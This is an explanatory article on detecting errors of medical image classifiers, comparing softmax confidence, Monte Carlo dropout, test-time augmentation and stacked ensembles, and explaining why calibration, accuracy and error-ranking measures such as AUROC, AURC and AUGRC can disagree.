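# Stacked ensembles and single-model uncertainty for detecting errors in medical image classification

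## What does it mean for a medical image classifier to detect its own errors?

A medical image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image such as a retinal photograph or a mammogram and outputs a probability that the patient has a given disease. Error detection means giving each answer an uncertainty score that is generally higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so that a doctor can look again at the cases with the highest scores. Researchers also call this problem selective classification, misclassification detection or failure detection.

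Uncertainty scores can come from several models or from one. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models, called members, and either their average answer or the spread of their answers can serve as a score. Single-model methods take less compute and instead vary the trained network or its input. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off, and test-time augmentation runs it on several altered copies of the same image. Whether an ensemble is worth the extra compute has to be tested, and the answer depends heavily on what is measured, because a method can make a classifier more accurate, or its probabilities more realistic, without making its remaining errors easier to find.

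### From a probability to a referral

A classifier for a single disease outputs a probability $\hat p(x)$ for an image $x$ and labels the image positive if $\hat p(x) \ge t$, where $t$ is a decision threshold, and negative otherwise. A referral rule adds a confidence score $g(x)$, which is high when uncertainty is low, and a second threshold $\tau$. The system accepts the label if $g(x) \ge \tau$ and otherwise sends the image to a human reader. The simplest confidence score is the probability that the classifier assigns to its predicted label. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) uses this score as the baseline for its benchmark of nine confidence scores.

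The workflow determines which mistakes a human sees. A screening programme can save a great deal of labour by showing doctors only the positive cases. A false positive then leads to a second look, but a false negative is much more serious because no one opens the image again and the patient may miss the best time for treatment. In *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*, Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) therefore propose that doctors also review the "uncertain negatives", the negative cases with the highest uncertainty scores. They focus on early disease, which is easy to misclassify and especially worth catching.

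Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, measured how sensitivity (the share of diseased cases caught) changes when specialists don't read the images a classifier marks as negative. They took 6,904 retinal photographs that three specialists had each graded and simulated a workflow in which the specialists saw only the positives of a commercial classifier. The classifier's thresholds aimed for 99% sensitivity on separate validation data. For diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, the specialists' reading load fell to between 7.3% and 8.0% of the images, and their average sensitivity fell from 0.917 to 0.884. Of the 436 positive images, one specialist missed 15 in the simulated workflow that they had caught when reading unaided.

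Real screening already uses referral by confidence. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged examinations it rated clearly normal, kept an alert ready for those it rated highly suspicious, and left the rest to the radiologists' judgement. Radiologists could still read the tagged examinations, and in the group with AI support they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged "normal". This rate is very low, but the true rate may be higher because the count omits any cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, use the term silent failure for a wrong label with high confidence, which the referral rule does not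 refer.

### Accuracy, calibration, error detection and outlier detection

Suppose there are 1,000 retinal photographs, 100 of them from diseased eyes, and the decision threshold is 0.5. Classifier A gives every photograph a disease probability of 0.10, so it labels them all healthy. Its accuracy, the share of correct labels, is 90%, but it misses every diseased eye.

Classifier A is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Of the photographs to which it gave a 10% probability of disease, exactly 10% show disease. None of this helps a doctor find the 100 misses, because every answer has the same confidence. Reviewing any 100 photographs would find about 10 of them.

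Classifier B outputs 0.40 for each diseased eye and 0.30 for each healthy one. It assigns the same labels as A, so its accuracy is the same. It is poorly calibrated, since every eye at 0.40 is diseased and no eye at 0.30 is. But error detection requires only that wrong answers rank as more uncertain than right ones, and B ranks them perfectly, so a doctor who reviews the 100 photographs closest to the threshold finds all 100 misses.

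Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) state in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that calibration and ranking are independent requirements, so a score can satisfy one without the other. They add that a hospital needs only the ranking to run a referral rule. It can choose the cut-off on validation images to meet a practical target, such as referring 20% of cases or letting at most 5% errors remain, without anyone having to read the score as a probability. Calibration matters when someone does read it that way, for example a doctor weighing a stated 30% risk against the harm of a biopsy.

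Detecting images unlike the training data, often called out-of-distribution detection, is a different goal again. If a clinic buys a new camera, a photograph of a healthy eye from that camera is an outlier, but the classifier makes no error if it labels the eye healthy. A photograph from the old camera that shows one faint lesion is not an outlier, yet the classifier may well miss the lesion. Jaeger and colleagues object that the usual test for outlier detectors rewards a detector for not flagging errors on ordinary images, even though most of the researchers who use the test say they want to detect errors. They also find the word "outlier" hard to define, because no clear line separates normal variation from a change in the source of the images.

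The two goals overlap in practice because a distribution shift, a change between the training images and the images seen in use, tends to produce errors. Bungert and colleagues distinguish shifts caused by corrupted images, unseen variants of a disease, and new scanners or clinical sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a shift found when 12 sites ran Google's mammography system on 9,266 cases without letting it influence care. The images differed enough from the earlier data that the decision threshold needed recalibration.

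### Measuring calibration and ranking

Let $N$ be the number of images and let $e_i = 1$ if the label for image $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compares, within each bin $B_m$, the average confidence with the share of correct labels:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

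The ideal expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Classifier A has an ECE of 0 because it is 90% confident in each "healthy" label and right 90% of the time. Classifier B is 60% confident in the 100 labels it gets wrong and 70% confident in the 900 it gets right. If the two groups fall in separate bins, its ECE is $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.33$.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, summed over the classes $c$, where $y_{ic}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise:

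$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c}\bigl(\hat p_{ic}-y_{ic}\bigr)^2$$

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) warn in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the Brier score mixes ranking with calibration. Of the two imaginary classifiers, A scores 0.18 and B scores 0.234. Because lower is better, the Brier score ranks A above B, even though A's confidence is useless for referral and B's confidence finds every error.

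The AUROC for misclassification isolates the ranking. AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and most readers of medical papers know it as a measure of how well a test separates the sick from the healthy. Here it measures how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

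$$\mathrm{AUROC}_f = P(g_{\text{right}} > g_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(g_{\text{right}} = g_{\text{wrong}})$$

An uninformative score gets an AUROC of 0.5, as classifier A does, and B gets 1. AUROC treats false alarms and missed diseases as the same kind of error, so a score that mostly catches false alarms can still get a high value. It also depends on which errors the classifier makes. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method that damages the classifier can raise the AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot.

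### A toy example, and why temperature scaling leaves the ranking alone

Bernhardt and colleagues used a simulation to show how much calibration and error detection can differ. They drew 10,000 values $x_i$ evenly between 0 and 1 and let each answer be correct with probability $x_i$, so half of the answers are wrong. Model 1 outputs $x_i$ as its confidence. Model 2 predicts the same labels but outputs $0.9 + 0.1x_i$, so its confidence never drops below 90%.

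Model 1 had an ECE of 0.02, which is due to random sampling. Model 2 had an ECE of 0.45, as expected from its average confidence of 95% and accuracy of 50%. Both had an AUROC for misclassification of 0.82, close to the exact value of 5/6 for this set-up. The AUROCs match because adding a constant to the confidences and multiplying them by a positive number does not change how the answers rank by confidence.

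The practical effect depends on how the cut-off is set. A rule that refers the least confident 20% of cases picks the same images from both models. A rule that accepts every answer with at least 90% confidence accepts about a tenth of Model 1's answers, of which roughly 95% are right, and all of Model 2's, of which half are right.

Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, changes a binary network's confidence in its predictions but not how the images rank by confidence. The network computes a real number $z$, its logit, and converts it to a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Temperature scaling divides the logit by a positive constant $T$, fitted on validation images, so that $\hat p = \sigma(z/T)$. If $T$ is greater than 1, every probability moves toward 0.5. With the decision threshold at 0.5, the confidence in the predicted label is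 $\sigma(|z|/T)$, which increases with $|z|$ for any positive $T$, so the ranking stays the same. For example, with $T = 2$, two images with logits of −1 and −3 go from disease probabilities of 0.27 and 0.05 to 0.38 and 0.18. Both are still classified as negative, and the prediction for the first is still the less certain.

The guarantee has limits. A decision threshold other than 0.5 has to be rescaled with the probabilities to keep the labels the same, though the order among the negatives stays the same either way. With three or more classes, a single temperature can change the order of the images, and so can scaling each ensemble member separately before averaging. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) say that calibration applied after training preserves accuracy but improves calibration only on data like the training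 data, and degrades when the data shift.

### Risk-coverage curves and the advantage of the accurate model

Hospitals care about the errors that remain after referral, and the risk-coverage curve shows these directly. Coverage is the share of cases that the system keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\ge\tau],\qquad \mathrm{risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\ge\tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\ge\tau]}$$

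Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Moving $\tau$ from strict to lenient traces a curve of risk against coverage. The area under it, the AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Medical researchers often flip this curve and plot accuracy against the share of data retained. Kurz, Hauser and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, reviewed 22 studies from 2016 to 2021 and found that researchers often ranked methods by how much accuracy rose as they discarded uncertain cases.

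Comparing classifiers by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) favours the more accurate one, even if its uncertainty score is no better at identifying errors. At full coverage the system refers no images, so the risk is the classifier's error rate, whatever the uncertainty score. If the score is random, the risk stays at about that rate at every coverage. Two models with random uncertainty scores and accuracies of 90% and 85% would therefore have AURCs of about 0.10 and 0.15, and the first would appear better at detecting its own errors. Bernhardt and colleagues single out ensembles as the case where this matters, because an ensemble is usually more accurate than any one of its members and can have a lower curve without ranking its predictions any better.

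The AURC also has a flaw of its own. Because selective risk divides by the number of accepted cases, an error among the most confident answers dominates the early part of the curve. Among 100 cases, an error in first place adds 0.052 to the AURC, while an error in fiftieth place adds only 0.007. Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, which divides by all $N$ cases instead:

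$$\mathrm{generalized\ risk}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\ge\tau]$$

The area under this curve, the AUGRC, can be read as the average rate of undetected errors. The same two errors now add 0.010 and 0.005. When Traub and colleagues used the AUGRC to re-rank 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the top three changed on five of them. On one set of everyday photographs, a dropout-based score had a better AURC than a rival with higher accuracy and better ranking, because of a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Medical labels have the same problem. Park and colleagues excluded 6.1% to 11.6% of images for age-related macular degeneration, another retinal disease, because specialists disagreed.

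The AUGRC does not remove the advantage of the accurate model, but it makes the size of that advantage visible. With acc for accuracy, Traub and colleagues derive

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC}_f)\cdot \mathrm{acc}\,(1-\mathrm{acc})+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{acc})^2$$

Suppose an ensemble has an accuracy of 0.90 and a single network 0.85, and both have an AUROC for misclassification of 0.80. The ensemble's AUGRC is 0.023 and the single network's is 0.037, even though both rank their errors equally well. If the single network's AUROC were 0.90, its AUGRC would be 0.024, still slightly worse than the ensemble's.

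Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. Bernhardt and colleagues want to know whether one confidence score is better than another, so they rely on the AUROC for misclassification and keep the classifier fixed where they can. Bungert and colleagues criticise them for judging scores in isolation, because preventing an error protects a patient as much as detecting one does. Both positions are sound for the questions they address. A hospital choosing a complete system should look at the AUGRC. Anyone claiming that ensembles are better at detecting errors should report accuracy and AUROC side by side, because the ensemble and the single network make different errors and a single combined figure does not separate gains in accuracy from gains in error detection.

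### Measures for a fixed amount of reading time

An area under a curve averages over every possible cut-off, including many that no clinic would use. A clinic usually knows how many extra images its doctors can read. For a review budget of $b$ images, the share of errors captured is

$$\mathrm{capture}(b)=\frac{\text{errors among the } b \text{ most uncertain cases}}{\text{all errors}}$$

Where doctors already see every positive, the relevant errors are the missed diseases, and the relevant pool is the negatives. For this setting Tan and colleagues define false-negative precision. Let $q$ be the percentage of negatives that the doctors will review, let $\mathcal I_q$ be the negatives with the highest uncertainty scores that make up that percentage, and let $z_i = 1$ if image $i$ truly shows disease. Then

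$$R_{\mathrm{FNP}}(q)=\frac{|\{i\in\mathcal I_q : z_i=1\}|}{|\mathcal I_q|}$$

False-negative precision is the chance that a reviewed negative is a missed disease. If a classifier calls 900 images negative, 30 of them wrongly, and doctors review the most uncertain 10%, they read 90 images. Finding 18 of the misses gives a false-negative precision of 0.20 (18 of 90) and a capture of 0.60 (18 of 30). Reading 90 negatives at random would give a precision of about 0.03. The highest possible precision is 0.33, because only 30 of the 90 reviewed images could be misses.

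False-negative precision also depends on the classifier's accuracy, and a worse classifier can score higher. If the misses double from 30 to 60 among the same 900 negatives and the capture stays at 0.60, the precision rises from 0.20 to 0.40, but 24 patients with disease remain undetected after review instead of 12.

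## How does a single trained model produce an uncertainty score?

A trained network gives the same output every time it processes the same image. The uncertainty score that needs the least computation uses this one output, the softmax probability. Monte Carlo dropout and test-time augmentation introduce variation over several passes and compute a score from the differing outputs.

### The softmax probability

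A classifier with several classes computes one logit $z_c$ for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$\hat p_c(x)=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes, the softmax probability is the logistic function of the difference between the logits. Either the highest probability or the entropy, $-\sum_c \hat p_c\log \hat p_c$, can serve as the score. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and is highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, both scores rank images by how close the probability is to 0.5. Computing either score requires only the single pass that the classifier needs anyway.

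Its weakness is that it treats the network's weights, the numbers learned in training, as certain. *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* (Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) points out that softmax probabilities describe a distribution over outputs but not over weights, so they leave out uncertainty about the model itself. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates the problem with an idealised two-class network that classifies a point far from all its training data with probability 1. The logit keeps growing as the input moves away from the boundary between the classes, and a logit of 10 already gives a probability of 0.99995, even if no training image resembled the input.

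Training a network to output its own confidence can be difficult. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, Sharma (2026) initially added an extra output to a brain tumour classifier to estimate its confidence. Within a few rounds of training, this output gave nearly the same value for every image, whether or not the classification was correct.

### Monte Carlo dropout

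Dropout began as a training technique against overfitting. At each training step the program switches off every unit in the chosen layers with probability $d$, the dropout rate, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one unit. Normally dropout stops when training ends. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same image through the network $K$ times, each time with a different random set of units switched off. If $\omega_k$ stands for the weights that remain active in pass $k$, the average probability and the spread are

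$$\bar p(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat p(x;\omega_k),\qquad s(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\hat p(x;\omega_k)-\bar p(x)\bigr)^2}$$

If four passes through the model give 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, their average is 0.70 and their standard deviation is 0.22. The average determines the label, and either the standard deviation or the entropy of the average can serve as the uncertainty score.

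Averaging probabilities over dropout passes can change how images rank by uncertainty, which temperature scaling cannot do for a binary classifier with a threshold of 0.5. Suppose image A has a logit of 6 in one pass and −1 in another, while image B has a logit of 2 in both. If the full network gives A the midpoint, 2.5, the softmax probabilities are 0.92 for A and 0.88 for B, so A looks more certain. The dropout averages are 0.63 for A and 0.88 for B, so A looks less certain. Whether the new ranking is better depends on whether the network tends to misclassify images with unstable logits.

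Training takes no longer, but each prediction takes $K$ passes. *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* reports that averaging over dropout passes raised the diagnostic performance of three networks by 1.39%, 1.92% and 2.24%. These figures do not measure error detection.

More passes reduce the random noise in the score. The standard error of the average is $s/\sqrt{K}$, where $s$ is the spread across passes and $K$ is the number of passes. For an image with a spread of 0.27, it is 0.06 after 20 passes and 0.027 after 100. In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) varied the number of passes from 10 to 100 on MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and found that the average uncertainty levelled off at 20 to 30. A little randomness remains at 20 passes. When Sharma repeated them on the same trained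 network, the accuracy changed by about one image in 1,112.

### The Bayesian reading of dropout

Gal and Ghahramani gave a theoretical reason to treat the dropout spread as uncertainty about the model. Many settings of the weights may fit the training data about equally well. Bayesian statistics describes them with a posterior, $p(\omega\mid D)$, a probability distribution over the weights $\omega$ given the training data $D$. The prediction for a new image is the average over all of them, weighted by how plausible each one is:

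$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\omega)\,p(\omega\mid D)\,d\omega$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani replace the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$, in which columns of the weight matrices are randomly set to zero, and look for the $q$ closest to the posterior. They show that, with suitable constants, this search minimises the same quantity as ordinary dropout training with a penalty on large weights. Training a network with dropout therefore already fits $q$, and averaging the predictions from $K$ passes with dropout left on estimates the integral. The exact result is for a deep Gaussian process with dropout before every weight layer, but image classifiers often use dropout in only a few layers.

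On this reading, the passes should agree where the training data determine the answer and disagree where they do not. Critics object that the dropout distribution has a fixed shape that the data cannot change. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) gives the example of a model with two weights, each either kept or set to zero. Dropout always produces four separate points for this model, even if the true posterior has a single smooth peak. The probability of keeping a unit is also a design choice, which ordinary dropout training does not update.

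### How the dropout rate and layer change the spread

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the consequence for a network simple enough to solve by hand. It adds up $n$ weights, drops each with probability $d$, and learns to predict a set of numbers whose average is $\bar y$. After training, the variance of its dropout outputs is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{n\,d\,(1-d)\,\bar y^2}{(n-nd+d)^2}$$

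The variance formula contains neither the number of training examples nor how much they vary. With 500 weights and an average of 10, the variance is 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5. Verdoja and Kyrki then trained such networks on 3,200 numbers with a standard deviation of either 1 or 10. The measured variances were 0.058 and 0.076 at a rate of 0.2, and 0.214 and 0.249 at a rate of 0.5. Making the data ten times noisier had a much smaller effect than changing the rate. In small non-linear networks, the spread also depended on the rate.

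Dropout spread depends on the dropout rate, so a spread of 0.1 has no fixed meaning, and spreads from networks with different rates are not comparable. Doubling every spread would not change which images are referred by rank, but the rate and the position of the dropout layers can also change the ranking. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) compares dropout positions in a network that outlines structures pixel by pixel. Dropout after each block of the encoder, the part that compresses the image, gave higher uncertainty but a lower AUROC for finding errors than a single dropout layer near the output (0.72 against 0.77).

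Where dropout is applied can greatly change the uncertainty score. In tests on genetic sequences, *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) reports a median standard deviation of 0.00002 with dropout in the last layer alone, and zero for about a tenth of the sequences. Dropout in every layer raised the standard deviation by one to two orders of magnitude. At a rate of 0.5 in every layer, the standard deviation reached 0.16 and the model was uncertain about every sequence.

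High dropout rates also damage the classifier. When Mosquera Rojas and colleagues raised the rate from 0.2 to 0.6, uncertainty rose throughout and the network generally became worse at telling tumour types apart. Calibration was best at 0.20 or 0.25, depending on the task. The best rate also depends on the data. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports that a rate of 0.1 worked best on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, but did badly on the larger ImageNet, where the researchers used 0.05.

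Medical researchers often choose the dropout rate by trial and error. *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels* describes 50 passes with a rate of 0.2 for knee osteoarthritis and for an eye disease of premature babies, and 0.1 for breast density. Concrete Dropout instead learns a rate for each layer during training. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that this method still switches units on and off, so it avoids an arbitrary rate but still restricts the shape of the distribution.

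### Dropout on retinal photographs

In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) applied Monte Carlo dropout to the detection of diabetic retinopathy. They wrote that researchers at the time were proposing deep-learning systems for medicine without any way to manage the risk of wrong answers. They trained networks on photographs from a public competition, which supplied 35,126 training images, and tested them on 53,576 others. They applied dropout after each convolutional layer, the layers that extract visual features, and kept the rate at 0.2 because higher rates caused problems in training. They ran each image through the network 100 times, which took less than 200 milliseconds per image.

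Three of their examples show how the score works. For one diseased eye, every pass gave a probability of disease of 1.0, so the spread was zero. A healthy eye had an average probability of 0.36 and a spread of 0.14, and the network labelled it correctly. Another healthy eye had an average of 0.68 and a spread of 0.27, and the network wrongly labelled it diseased.

Leibig and colleagues then referred the images with the highest spread. After they referred 20%, accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, against about 87% when they referred images at random. The errors left after referral made up at most 8% of all images, down from about 13%. The referred fifth therefore contained at least about 38% of the errors, compared with the 20% expected from random referral. The gain also held on 1,200 photographs from a separate collection, Messidor, where the AUROC for detecting any retinopathy rose from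 0.936 to 0.968 on the images that remained after 30% referral.

As a baseline, Leibig and colleagues switched dropout off and referred images by the entropy of the single softmax output. This improved the AUROC for disease on the remaining images less than dropout did, and for mild disease it did worse than random referral until they had referred about 30% of the images. For a different network, trained by a competition entrant, they found the softmax output a usable guide to uncertainty. They compared the scores by this AUROC, which does not directly measure how well each score ranks errors. The entropy of the dropout average did about as well as the spread, so averaging the passes was enough to get the benefit.

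A high dropout spread tended to mark difficult decisions. With the cut-off at a spread of 0.2, nearly 20% of the referred images came from patients with one diseased and one healthy eye, compared with about 8% of the images the system kept. The spread was poor at detecting unfamiliar images, although it would be expected to do this well under the Bayesian interpretation. Everyday photographs from ImageNet had higher uncertainty on average than retinal images, but many ordinary retinal images also had high uncertainty, so the two groups were hard to separate. A separate program trained to recognise the network's usual internal features separated them clearly.

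### Test-time augmentation

Test-time augmentation leaves the network alone and changes the image. If $a_1,\dots,a_K$ are alterations such as flips, small rotations, crops or changes in brightness, the average is

$$\bar p(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat p\bigl(a_k(x)\bigr)$$

and the spread follows from the same formula as for dropout. The cost is again $K$ passes. The method works on any trained classifier, including one without dropout layers. The important settings are the type and strength of the alterations, the number of copies and whether the original image is among them. A horizontal flip only moves pixels around, whereas a rotation by 15 degrees has to compute new pixel values by interpolation, which blurs fine detail.

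Strictly, augmentation measures how sensitive one fixed network is to the chosen image changes. Researchers usually describe it as measuring data uncertainty, the noise and ambiguity in the image, and describe dropout as measuring model uncertainty, the gaps in what the network has learned. Suppose a network was trained without examples of a rare retinal disease and labels an affected eye healthy with a probability of 0.98. If flips and brightness changes do not disturb the features it relies on, every copy gets about 0.98 and the spread is close to zero, even though the network has learned nothing about the disease. The spread can also be wide for a small lesion that the network recognises whenever it is in view, because some crops cut it off at the edge of the photograph. Stronger rotations would widen the spread further without any change in the patient or the photograph.

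Altered copies can also make the classifier less accurate. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, trained four models on unaltered images of only 28 × 28 pixels from each of three public medical image sets: colorectal tissue slides, skin lesions and blood cells. Averaging predictions over 50 altered copies reduced accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations. The largest loss was on the tissue slides, where ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, fell from 87.0% to 55.4%. The one gain was on skin lesions, where the same type of network rose from 74.2% to 75.8%.

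Medeiros attributes the losses mainly to batch normalisation, a step that rescales signals inside the network using averages recorded during training. Altered images don't match those averages. Batch normalisation cannot fully explain the losses, because two simpler models without it also lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells. Changing brightness, contrast and sharpness did less harm than flipping, rotating and cropping. Keeping the original image helped when there were few copies, but the benefit faded from about ten copies. Medeiros says in the abstract that adding copies made the losses worse, but reports in the results that convolutional networks lost most with a single altered copy and partly recovered with more.

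The experiment shows the risk of a mismatch between training and use. Larger images, or networks trained on rotated and cropped images, might give better results. Medeiros compared the average with a single softmax pass on accuracy and calibration but did not test how well either detects errors. A hospital could avoid the loss of accuracy by taking the label from the original image and using the copies only for the uncertainty score, but that score would still need testing.

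### Dropout and augmentation on the same spinal scans

Brenzikofer, Monzon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Central Canal Stenosis Deep Learning Classifier*, applied both methods to one network, using 25 dropout passes and 9 augmented passes. The network graded narrowing of the spinal canal in the lower back as normal/mild, moderate or severe. The MRI scans came from 1,974 patients, and the test set had 1,307 normal/mild discs, 108 moderate and 65 severe.

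They report that the dropout spread was larger for moderate and severe narrowing, while the augmentation spread was largest for normal or mild discs. The figures behind this contrast are questionable. The variances they give for augmentation go up to 4.5, far more than any set of probabilities can have. For normal or mild discs under augmentation, they give a median standard deviation of 0.19 and an upper quartile of 0.16, but a median cannot exceed the upper quartile. They also computed the spread on the probability of the true grade, which a clinic would not know. The entropy of the average does not need the true grade, and it does not show the contrast. Under both methods, it was lowest for normal or mild discs and higher for the other two grades.

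Under both methods, entropy was significantly higher for misclassified discs than for correctly classified ones in the normal or mild grade and in the severe grade. There was no significant difference in the moderate grade, where the network mislabelled nearly three in ten discs. Brenzikofer and colleagues suggest that dropout is the more stable guide because its spread is smaller, but the spread may be smaller simply because switching off some units near the end of a network disturbs the network less than altering the whole image does. They checked the calibration of the plain softmax probabilities and found an ECE of around 0.15 for each grade, but did not test how well those probabilities rank errors.

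### Withholding the least certain brain scans

After the extra confidence output failed, Sharma tried Monte Carlo dropout on 7,200 public MRI images, classifying each as one of three types of brain tumour or no tumour. An early version reached 98.9% accuracy, but only because near-identical images were in both the training and test sets. Sharma then kept each group of near-duplicates on one side of the split and trained two kinds of network from five random starts each. Both used a dropout rate of 0.3 in the final layers and 20 passes per image, with the entropy of the average prediction as the uncertainty score.

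Accuracy on the 1,112 test images was 0.962 for one network and 0.964 for the other. When Sharma withheld the 5% of images with the highest entropy, accuracy on the rest rose to 0.980 for both. The network with 0.962 accuracy made about 43 errors, of which about 21 were in the 1,056 images that remained. A radiologist who reviewed the 56 or so withheld images would therefore find about half of the errors, while a random selection of the same size would contain about two. The source has no patient identifiers, so scans from one patient may appear in both training and test data, which could make these results too favourable. Sharma also did not test the networks on images from another source.

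The improvement is good evidence that the entropy score finds errors, but not that dropout was necessary. Sharma never ranked the errors by the single softmax pass and used it only to study calibration, where its ECE was slightly better than that of the dropout average (0.066 against 0.070 for one network and 0.072 against 0.074 for the other). Mosquera Rojas and colleagues' dropout score reached an AUROC for misclassification of 0.73 to 0.84 on three glioma tasks, but they compared it only with ensemble methods, not with a single softmax pass. That comparison could matter, because Kurz and colleagues describe a study by Linmans and colleagues of breast cancer slides in which Monte Carlo dropout did no better than the plain softmax output.

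## How is a stacked ensemble built, and does combining models improve calibration?

An ensemble combines its members' predictions into one probability. The simplest way is to average them. A stacked ensemble instead uses another model, which learns from labelled images how much weight to give each member.

Averaging tends to make predictions less confident. That improves calibration when the members are overconfident and harms it when they are already well calibrated.

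### Wolpert's procedure

Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, proposed training the second-level model on the members' answers to examples they had not seen. For a classifier of one disease, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Split the $N$ labelled images into $J$ groups, called folds, and keep all images of one patient in the same fold.
2. For each fold, train every member on the other $J-1$ folds and record its logit for each image in the fold left out.
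3. Collect the results in a table. Each image now has one logit per member, always from a model that never trained on that image, and its true label.
4. Fit the second-level model to this table, so that it learns to predict the label from the logits.
5. Train every member again on all $N$ images. For a new patient, run the members and pass their logits to the second-level model.

A common choice for the second-level model is logistic regression:

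$$\hat p_{\text{stack}}(x)=\sigma\bigl(w_0+w_1z_1(x)+\dots+w_Mz_M(x)\bigr)$$

Here $z_m(x)$ is the logit of member $m$, and the weights $w_0,\dots,w_M$ are the only numbers that step 4 has to learn.

Wolpert mostly left out one example at a time, which is too slow for neural networks. Even with five folds, nine network designs require training 45 temporary networks and 9 final ones. A faster variant reserves a separate set of labelled images for the second-level model. Each member then trains only once, but no member learns from the reserved images.

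Wolpert called the choice of members, inputs and second-level model a "black art". *Issues in Stacked Generalization* later examined two of these choices and found that stacking works best when the second-level model receives the members' confidence, not only their labels. A label is the same whether the member's confidence was 0.51 or 0.99.

Wolpert also showed that two familiar methods are special cases of stacking. Choosing the member with the lowest cross-validation error amounts to using a second-level model that outputs that member's prediction unchanged, and plain averaging amounts to using one that makes no use of its training data. He regarded both as crude and expected more sophisticated second-level models to do better, perhaps much better.

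### Why the second-level model needs unseen images

If step 2 used the members' predictions on their own training images, information about the labels would leak into the second-level model. Suppose half of the images show disease. Member A has memorised its training images and gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on every one. On new images it still gives 0.99 to its chosen class but is right only 70% of the time. Member B gives 0.85 to its chosen class and is right 85% of the time on both training and new images.

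A makes no mistakes in a table built from training predictions, so the fit keeps raising A's weight until the stacked ensemble follows its least accurate member. In a table built from unseen images, A's predictions of 0.99 are correct 70% of the time. A's logit of 4.60 should then be 0.85, so the second-level model learns a weight of about 0.18 for A and, if the two members err independently within each class, a weight of 1 for B. When A calls a new image diseased and B calls it healthy, the correct probability of disease is 0.29, but the ensemble fitted to training predictions gives a probability close to 1.

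A weight of 0.18 on one logit has the same effect as temperature scaling with $T = 5.4$. A logistic second-level model can therefore correct each member's overconfidence and combine the members in the same step, provided that the predictions in its training table come from models that did not train on the same patients. If two photographs of the same eye were in different folds, a model could train on one and predict the other, so the first step keeps each patient in one fold.

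### Deep ensembles, mixed averaged ensembles and the word "stacking"

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks of one design, trained on the same data from different random starts. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty quality, although they are among the most computationally demanding methods. Bagging also uses one design but trains each member on a different subset of the images, often the cross-validation subsets, which adds another source of disagreement among the members. A mixed averaged ensemble takes a plain average over networks of different designs. Only a stacked ensemble needs extra labelled data, or extra rounds of training, to learn how to combine its members.

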